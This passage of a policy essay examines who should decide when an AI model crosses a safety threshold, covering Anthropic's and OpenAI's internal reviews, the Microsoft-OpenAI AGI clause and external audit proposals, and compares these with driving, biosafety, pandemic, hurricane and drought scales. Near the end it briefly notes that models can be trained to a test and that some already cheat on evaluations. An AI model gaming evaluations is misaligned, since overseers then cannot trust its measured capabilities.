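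The review depends on Anthropic's own conclusion, which is a weakness because a company that wrongly thinks it is below the threshold doesn't have to get the review that might correct it. METR thought that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the threshold, months before the company's announcement. In the meantime, the policy called for outside review only if the company chose it or the trust requested it. Anthropic itself recommends that third parties eventually determine which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

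OpenAI also keeps the decision inside the company. Its leadership decides, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI created in the 2023 draft of its Preparedness Framework. The group brings together staff from across the company to help leaders and the board prepare for safety decisions.

A committee of the board sits above it. OpenAI (2024) set up the Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations to the full board. The committee's members included the chief executive, Sam Altman. The company later made it an independent oversight committee with authority to delay launches, according to Peters, in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*. OpenAI said the committee had reviewed the safety assessment of its o1 model and would receive regular reports on later models. The authority to delay launches makes the committee a stronger check than one that only advises,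 but its members are still directors of the organisation they oversee.

The committee now belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and covers all of OpenAI, including its commercial arm. Zico Kolter chairs it, and the foundation has also appointed Paul Christiano, a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation who has worked on evaluating advanced models. His experience should make the committee better informed. His appointment also suggests that few people have this expertise, which will make it hard to staff a company's oversight body and a government's evaluator with entirely separate people.

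Developers still write these policies, even with new laws in place. OpenAI, for example, wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to serve as the safety framework that California's frontier AI law calls for.

### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

The best-known milestone with real consequences was a commercial one, OpenAI reaching AGI, which affected some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI by October 2025. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the idea back to 2019, when OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies".

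OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is hard to apply in a contract. According to a 2024 report in The Information that Willison quotes, the companies' 2023 agreement instead said OpenAI would have AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This test suited a financial agreement, but it would have been a strange way to describe intelligence, because an excellent system could fail it if competitors copied the system and drove down prices.

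Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025), and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. On 28 October, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any such declaration. The terms changed again on 27 April 2026.

| Right or payment | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
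| Microsoft's exclusive rights, including sole cloud sales of OpenAI's programming interface | Until AGI | No longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell through any cloud company |
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Until 2032, including models developed after AGI | Until 2032 |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or until 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
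| OpenAI's payments of a share of its revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Until 2030, up to a cap, whatever OpenAI's technical progress |

OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) mention neither AGI nor the panel in their announcements of the new terms, although two months earlier they had said that the definition and the process were unchanged. Willison infers that the clause is gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the same. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that no panel remains and that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce AGI. The payments and the product licence clearly no longer depend on AGI. Whether the research rights still do is less certain, because the announcements don't cover them.

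The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's plan to sell through Amazon prompted the talks. The companies didn't say they found the milestone unworkable.

The panel's design is more useful evidence than its disappearance. The panel could check a declaration of AGI only after OpenAI made one. That made sense when the worry was that OpenAI would declare AGI too early, which it had a commercial reason to do. But a developer may prefer not to declare that its model has reached a level that triggers safeguards, so a panel that waits for a declaration might never meet. Anthropic's rule for mandatory external review has a similar flaw, although the trust's power to request a review reduces it. An outside assessor of safeguards therefore needs the power to open an inquiry itself.

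Microsoft also had money at stake and could bargain over the terms. The people a weak safety threshold would endanger are not represented in such a negotiation unless a public body acts for them.

### Proposals for outside control

In a 30 November 2026 essay, Amodei proposed giving public bodies that role. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, companies would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to employees'. Regulators could block training, internal use or release if they found the risk unacceptable. Amodei argued that voluntary commitments weren't enough because one careless company could endanger the public even if the others followed the rules.

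Under this proposal, much as in the argument for separate owners, testers would report what a model can do and a regulator would decide whether the risk is acceptable. Amodei also wants the law to stop companies from training or deploying models that cross specified capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Legislators would still have to decide who writes the thresholds. If the companies wrote them, the regulator would be enforcing the companies' own limits.

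One of his ideas would tie a duty to general progress. For 60 to 90 days, developers could not use a new frontier model with significantly greater capabilities in research on improving future models. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day version. A developer that wanted to avoid the wait would have a reason to call its new model a modest improvement, but its sales staff would want to call it a breakthrough. A regulator could use the advertising as evidence, which would help with enforcement.

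Brundage and colleagues propose a system of private auditors, so that companies don't end up "checking their own homework". The audits have four levels of assurance, from lower levels where auditors depend heavily on information from the company to a highest level where they could rule out any significant deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1, the best of current practice, for all frontier developers, and Level 2 soon for the leading ones. They think Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible, so for now an audit can make it harder for a company to mislead the public but can't prevent it.

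They would also require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" could withdraw accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. But auditors check a company's claims and practices against existing standards, so someone else would still have to decide how much risk those standards allow.

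### The costs of separation

Developers know their models best. METR relied on scores from OpenAI and on access to Anthropic's internal research when it assessed the two companies' models. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely contains enough detail, and that developers who grant private access can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessors publish. Developers' better access to information is a good reason to let them run the first tests, but a weaker reason to let them make the final decision, because a law could give outsiders a right to the information.

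Two assessors may also disagree, and the results then depend on how the rule combines their judgements. Suppose that each would catch 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones, and that their mistakes are independent. If one flag is enough, together they would catch 96% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 19% of harmless ones. If both must flag a model, those figures fall to 64% and 1%.

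| Rule | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One assessor decides | 80% | 10% |
| Safeguards apply only if both agree | 64% | 1% |
| Either assessor can require safeguards | 96% | 19% |

The October 2025 agreement required both OpenAI and the panel to agree, which protects against premature claims. Amodei's proposal would let either the company or the regulator stop a release, which is better when missing a dangerous model would do much more harm than a false alarm. But it would produce almost twice as many false alarms as a single assessor. How many more dangerous models it would catch also depends on how independent the two assessors' mistakes are. An outside body that only reread the developer's test results would repeat most of the developer's errors.

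Dividing responsibility can also leave gaps. If the owner of a progress scale reports a large jump in hacking skill but the safety body has no threshold for hacking, both could do their jobs properly and nobody would add protections. One remedy is to require the safety body to investigate any large jump in the published measurements. The owner of the progress scale could then prompt an inquiry but couldn't impose or remove a safeguard by changing the scale.

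An outside owner may also be slow. Amodei described a six-week delay as substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic's 14-day wait would end before a 30-day external review did. Models change after a review, too. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically when their key assumptions no longer hold.

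If the developer can release the model while the outside body deliberates, a slow decision puts the public at risk. A rule that makes the developer wait shifts the burden of delay to the company and gives it a good reason to hand over its test results quickly.

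## How other fields handled scales used for both jobs

Morris and colleagues modelled their AI levels on those for driving automation, and Anthropic based its safety levels on biosafety. People in both older fields had to decide whether a level should carry duties, as did the bodies behind pandemic phases and hurricane categories. All four fields kept descriptions separate from duties to some degree. US drought policy, by contrast, has tied payments to a descriptive scale since 2008.

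### Driving levels and the legal meaning of "self-driving"

SAE International, an engineering society, first published its levels of driving automation in January 2014, in a standard called J3016.

| SAE level | What the vehicle does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings and momentary help, such as emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Drives and supervises |
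| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Drives and supervises |
| 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | Takes over when the vehicle asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving in certain conditions, and stops itself if nobody takes over | Nothing, in those conditions |
| 5 | Does all the driving in any conditions a person could manage | Nothing |

According to SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), someone using a feature at Levels 0 to 2 is still driving, even with their feet off the pedals, while from Level 3 up the vehicle is driving.

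SAE International's *Automated Driving* (2014), a summary of the standard, calls the levels "descriptive rather than normative and technical rather than legal". SAE International (2016) adds that the standard imposes no requirements on driving systems, but lists "answering questions of scope" in laws and regulations as one of its purposes. So SAE expected lawmakers to use its levels to say which vehicles a rule covers, but to write the rule themselves.

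A bigger obstacle to using the levels as triggers is that a feature's level records what its designers intended it to do. SAE defines levels this way because it thinks no complete set of tests could conclusively verify one. That is reasonable for engineers, since a team that wants to let drivers look away has to build a different product from one that wants them to keep watching. But a legal duty tied to the level would depend on the manufacturer's account of its own intentions, and a badly made feature would count as Level 3 if its designers meant it to. The Levels of AGI avoid this problem because they grade demonstrated ability.

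#### Why Britain wrote its own test

The Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission advise on law reform in Britain. Their report *Automated Vehicles* (2022) recommends a legal threshold called "self-driving" that isn't tied to any SAE level.

The commissions needed a single clear line because crossing it would change who was legally responsible for the driving. Below the line, the person behind the wheel is responsible. Above it, that person could not be prosecuted for speeding, running a red light or dangerous driving while the feature was on, and the company that had put the vehicle forward for authorisation would answer to a regulator instead. The commissions accepted that the technology improves by degrees, but a person who has been told they can look away can't be blamed for failing to notice a hazard.

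The commissions found that drawing the line for self-driving between SAE Levels 2 and 3, the obvious candidate, would require too much of people. Under the SAE standard, a Level 3 user doesn't have to watch the road but should notice an evident failure, such as a tyre blow-out, and pull over. Even fully attentive drivers often handle blow-outs badly because they panic and brake hard. Crashes involving blow-outs killed 612 people in the United States in 2019. The commissions thought someone looking up from a film would do worse, and that the vehicle was better placed to deal with the problem. They concluded that a self-driving vehicle must be safe enough even if the person responds only to a clear and timely request to take over.

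The boundary between Levels 3 and 4 didn't work either. It is supposed to depend on whether the vehicle can reach a stable, stopped condition by itself, but stopping in its current lane can count. A Level 3 vehicle may manage this in some circumstances, and a Level 4 vehicle may fail to after a rare, catastrophic fault. Engineers can tolerate a blurred boundary, but a court deciding whether someone committed a crime would struggle with it. The commissions also found that people understood the levels very differently, even within the industry. Many had looked only at SAE's one-page chart, not the 41-page standard.

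France did write an SAE level into its law. Its rules for "partially automated vehicles", defined in terms of Level 3, require the user to take back control immediately when a police officer signals or an emergency vehicle needs to pass. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission had "grave reservations" about such duties, pointing out that a user who is deaf or playing loud music may not hear a siren. They worried that lawmakers would impose these duties because the vehicle couldn't perform a task, without asking whether a distracted person could. When a level is defined by how work is divided between a machine and a person, lawmakers can easily make the person legally responsible for whatever the machine can't do.

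#### What the Act requires

Parliament adopted most of this approach in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. A vehicle satisfies the self-driving test if its makers intend one of its features to let it travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. "Autonomously" means that equipment controls the vehicle and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. The test still depends partly on the makers' intention, as the SAE levels do, but intention alone no longer qualifies a vehicle.

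The test depends on where and how the vehicle will travel, so a car could pass on motorways but fail in town centres. Each authorisation has to specify the feature, the places and circumstances it covers, and whether someone must be ready to take over. Feng and colleagues propose similar autonomy certificates for AI agents, each covering one system in one setting.

The Secretary of State, a government minister, makes the decision and must also write a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and the first version needs the approval of both Houses of Parliament. Later revisions take effect after 40 days unless either House objects. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission had treated the choice of safety standard as a political judgement, because the people they consulted disagreed about whether automated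 vehicles should be slightly or much safer than human drivers. SAE cannot change a British company's obligations by editing J3016, which is the protection that separate owners are meant to provide.

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* also uses one definition with two standards of evidence. To authorise a vehicle, the minister must be of the opinion that it satisfies the test. To suspend the authorisation, the minister only has to plan an investigation and suspect that the vehicle no longer satisfies the test or has broken a traffic law or a condition of the authorisation. The suspension can't outlast the investigation unless the minister is satisfied that the problem is real. A rule can therefore use one definition but require different evidence for different decisions, provided that it states both standards.

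The commissions kept the law linked to the SAE standard by borrowing its terms for the task of driving and for the conditions a feature is designed to handle. They also thought people still needed to know the SAE levels to compare different countries' rules. They chose the term "self-driving" partly because SAE discourages it, which left them free to give it a precise legal meaning, and they recommended making it a crime to market an unauthorised feature as self-driving. No similar rule restricts how companies use the term "AGI".

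Britain avoided a shared scale rather than repairing one that had failed, so this case shows what careful lawyers expected to go wrong. The scheme has had little testing. An official online copy of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* marks the part containing the self-driving test as "prospective", meaning it was not yet in force.

### Risk groups and biosafety levels

Biosafety has two scales, both numbered 1 to 4. Risk groups classify organisms by how much harm they can do, and biosafety levels classify laboratories by how well they contain organisms, from basic laboratories at level 1 to maximum-containment laboratories at level 4. WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020) repeats the risk group definitions from the 2004 edition.

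| Risk group | Danger to the individual | Danger to the community |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or low | None or low |
| 2 | Moderate, usually treatable | Low |
| 3 | High, but treatable | Low, because it doesn't ordinarily spread between people |
| 4 | High, usually without effective treatment | High, because it spreads readily |

These definitions describe an organism but don't cover the work being done with it. WHO says in the 2020 manual that pairing the two scales had led to the "misconception" that an organism's risk group directly corresponds to the laboratory's biosafety level. The actual danger also depends on the procedure and the staff's competence. WHO gives the example of a vial of blood containing Ebola virus, which poses no risk to laboratory workers until they come into contact with the blood.

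WHO also works through a series of tasks that all involve the same kind of organism, which can infect people in small doses, spreads through the air and responds to treatment.

| Task | Risk before precautions | Example of suitable precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic test on a sputum sample after inactivating the organism | Very low | Core requirements, the basic good practice for any laboratory |
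| Preparing a sputum smear for the microscope | Low | Core requirements |
| Growing the organism on solid material to test antibiotics | Medium | Core requirements and respiratory protection |
| Growing less than 50 millilitres to study strains, including drug-resistant ones | High | Core requirements and a ventilated safety cabinet |
| Growing more than 10 litres to infect animals through the air | High | Core requirements, a safety cabinet and respiratory protection |

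A rule that matched the laboratory to the risk group would require the same containment for every row. If that containment suited the last task, a clinic that only ran the genetic test would pay for equipment it didn't need. WHO takes that cost seriously because it wants laboratories in poorer countries to be able to diagnose diseases. Containment suited to the genetic test would put the people growing 10 litres in serious danger.

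The equivalent mistake with AI is to choose safeguards based only on a model's abilities. Anthropic made this mistake more likely until October 2024 by using its ASL numbers for models as well as safeguards.

The two biosafety scales always had separate definitions, and WHO introduced a framework for risk assessment in the 2004 edition, 16 years before it complained about the misconception. People still confused the two, probably in part because both scales have four numbered steps and a "risk group 3 organism" sounds like it belongs in a "level 3 laboratory". An AI regulator that gave its safeguards the same numbers as a capability scale could expect the same confusion, even if it defined the two separately.

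#### What replaced the link

Under the fourth edition of WHO's Laboratory Biosafety Manual, laboratories start with a risk assessment. They estimate the likelihood and consequences of an accidental exposure or release, decide how much risk is acceptable, and choose precautions that bring the risk down to that level. They have to repeat the assessment when the organism, procedure, staff or equipment changes. WHO groups precautions into core requirements, heightened control measures and maximum containment measures. It expects most clinical and diagnostic work to need only the core requirements, and very few laboratories in the world to need maximum containment measures.

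WHO (2021) says the revision took five years and involved a wide range of outside groups. It drew partly on a review of recent laboratory infections, which found that human factors, rather than equipment failures, had caused most of them. That is a good reason to consider staff competence, but it doesn't show whether the new approach prevents more infections than the old one.

UAB's *The 4th edition of the WHO Laboratory Biosafety Manual has been published* (2021), a notice from a university in Barcelona, overstates the change when it says that the new edition "discards" both risk groups and biosafety levels. WHO still lists risk groups as one of three ways for governments to organise national rules, along with rules for particular activities and rules for listed organisms, and notes that many countries combine them. It warns governments not to copy each other's classifications, because people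 in one country may lack immunity to an organism that is common in another. Laboratories have to follow national rules before they make their own choices.

WHO also kept a link between levels and precautions. Its new scheme matches very low and low risks to core requirements, medium and high risks to heightened measures, and very high risks to maximum containment. The table is fixed, but it starts from the risk of a particular piece of work. Such a table would still work for the uneven model from the first section, because the assessment would include the model's skill with weapons and the people who could use it. The hard judgements would be made in the assessment, and two laboratories could reach different answers about the same procedure.

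Anthropic's 2026 policy moved in a similar direction when it replaced fixed lists of future controls with arguments that the risk is low. However, a national regulator often checks a laboratory's assessment of its own risk, and most AI developers don't yet have an equivalent regulator.

### Pandemic phases

WHO's 2009 guidance on pandemic influenza defined six phases and recommended actions for countries at each one. The phases measured how widely a new flu virus was spreading between people. On 11 June 2009, WHO declared Phase 6, the highest, because the H1N1 "swine flu" virus was spreading in communities in more than one region of the world.

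The WHO's pandemic phases did not measure severity. H1N1 killed many people, but most cases were fairly mild, and governments had generally written their plans for something much worse. A government that followed its Phase 6 plan risked overreacting, and one that departed from it had to explain why it was ignoring the top level of the scale. The phase was also global, so a country with few cases was in the same phase as one with a large outbreak.

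When WHO declared Phase 6, contracts took effect that committed some governments to spending large sums on vaccines. Critics accused WHO of exaggerating the danger to help the manufacturers. A 2011 independent review found no evidence of wrongdoing, but it recommended simpler phases and better ways to measure severity. Even an honest organization can lose some of its credibility when its description of a situation has financial consequences, because outsiders can't easily tell whether they influenced it.

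In 2013, WHO changed its guidance to use four phases (interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition) that describe the global situation, and advised each country to decide what to do based on its own risk assessment. WHO's Director-General can still declare a pandemic, and regulators and parties to contracts can still use that declaration. But the declaration is now a separate decision from the phase, so WHO can describe the spread of a virus without triggering other actions.

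Like the old phases, a general capability level measures only part of the danger. Spread is part of the danger from a virus, and general competence is part of the danger from some AI systems, so a scale of either is a plausible guide to action. People may not notice what the scale leaves out until an unusual case arrives.

### Hurricane categories

The Saffir-Simpson scale puts hurricanes into five categories by the speed of their sustained winds. Until 2010, it also gave each category a range for storm surge, the rise in the sea that a storm pushes ashore. The ranges implied that stronger winds meant higher water, but surge also depends on the storm's size, its speed of travel and the shape of the seabed, so the ranges could badly mislead people.

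| Hurricane | Category at landfall | Surge given by the old scale | Highest surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charley, Florida, 2004 | 4 | 13 to 18 feet | 6 to 8 feet |
| Ike, Texas, 2008 | 2 | 6 to 8 feet | 15 to 20 feet |

Hurricane Charley had a higher category than Hurricane Ike, but it was much smaller and its storm surge was less dangerous. Anyone who used the category to decide whether to leave the coast would have had more reason to flee Charley's surge than Ike's.

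This is the closest of the four cases to the problem of a general capability score. Wind speed and surge tend to rise together, so the old scale was right on average, but people needed to know about the particular storm approaching. Underestimating the surge was also worse than overestimating it, because an unnecessary evacuation is expensive but staying through a surge can be fatal.

The US National Hurricane Center dropped the surge figures from the scale in 2010 and renamed it the Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Wind Scale. Since 2017, forecasters have issued separate storm surge warnings for stretches of coast where the water could threaten lives. A weak hurricane can now bring a surge warning, and parts of the coast may have none during a strong hurricane.

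The category is still a useful guide to wind damage, and the same government service is responsible for both the category and the surge warning. This case therefore supports defining the two separately, but not putting different organizations in charge of them. Forecasters gain little by making a storm look weaker than it is, so there was little reason to give one of the jobs to someone else.

Even after the scale changed, news reports still lead with the category, and many people still take it as a measure of overall danger. Hurricane Florence was only a Category 1 storm when it reached North Carolina in 2018, but its surge and heavy rain caused disastrous flooding. A regulator that adds separate AI triggers should expect the public to keep watching the general score.

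### A drought scale that also triggers payments

The US Drought Monitor is a weekly map that began in 1999. Government scientists and a research centre at the University of Nebraska produce it. Its five categories run from D0 (abnormally dry) to D4 (exceptional drought). Farmers, journalists and water managers use it to follow conditions across the country.

In 2008, Congress made the same categories a trigger for payments to ranchers who lose grazing land to drought, and in 2014 it made the payment programme permanent. Under the 2014 rules, a rancher could receive one monthly payment if any part of the county had been in D2, severe drought, for at least eight consecutive weeks of the normal grazing season. If the county reached D3, extreme drought, at any time in the season, the rancher could receive three monthly payments.

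The arrangement has lasted, which suggests that both the people who describe droughts and the people who pay drought aid find it useful. A study of whether the money reached the right ranchers would be stronger evidence. The map is also coarse for deciding who gets aid, because a ranch can be dry in a county that isn't, or can qualify because of conditions at the other end of the county.

The drought scale works for payments partly because it measures the harm they are meant to cover, or something very close to it. A drought rated severe on the map is usually bad for grass, whereas a hurricane rated weak can still bring a deadly surge. The payments also increase as the drought gets worse, and a mistake costs a limited sum of money. A wrong safeguard decision about a model that can help make a biological weapon could do much more damage and be impossible to reverse.

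Even here, the category is only part of the rule. Congress also set a minimum duration, a place and a season, and required the rancher to own or lease suitable land and livestock. Anthropic's threshold for automated research similarly adds clauses to a measure of general progress.

The Drought Monitor also divides responsibility sensibly. The map's producers decide the category, and Congress decides what benefits it brings. Ranchers gain from a higher category and have a reason to press for one, but they don't draw the map. An AI developer that graded its own model would be deciding a rating in which it had a stake.

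### How far the comparison with AI goes

The people who fixed these scales could check them against events. Hurricanes come ashore every year, and forecasters can measure the water afterwards. Laboratories record infections, and doctors could see within months that H1N1 was mostly mild. The worst dangers covered by AI safety policies haven't happened, so nobody can compare a capability level with a record of AI-assisted pandemics. An AI scale could therefore be as wrong as the old surge figures, with no event like Hurricane Ike to reveal the error.

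The older scales also mostly measured things, such as storm winds, that don't respond to being measured. But an AI developer can train a model for a test or stop just short of a threshold, and some models already cheat on evaluations. Driving automation is the closest match in this respect, because companies design the vehicles and have a commercial interest in the result. Britain chose both a separate test and a separate decision-maker for it.

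In all of these fields, public bodies could change the rules, although WHO can only advise governments. AI mostly lacks such an outside authority. This makes using one scale for both jobs riskier than it was for hurricanes, where the scale's owner had little to gain from revising it.

AI scales also need faster revision than these public bodies managed. WHO took five years to revise its laboratory manual, and Britain took more than two years to turn the commissions' recommendations into an Act. At the doubling rate that AISI estimated in February 2026, the cyber tasks that AI models can complete would become about 7,000 times as long in five years. That rate almost certainly won't last that long, but a body that took five years to notice and correct a bad AI scale would be correcting it for models that nobody used any more. Anthropic has revised its thresholds much faster than any of these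 public bodies could have, which is an advantage of leaving a scale with its developer.

The choice of cases may also make shared scales look worse than they are. This section covers driving and biosafety because AI researchers cited them, and the pandemic and hurricane scales are well known partly because they failed publicly. A scale that has done both jobs for decades without trouble attracts much less attention. These cases, four where the jobs were separated and one where they stayed combined, therefore can't show how often combined scales fail.
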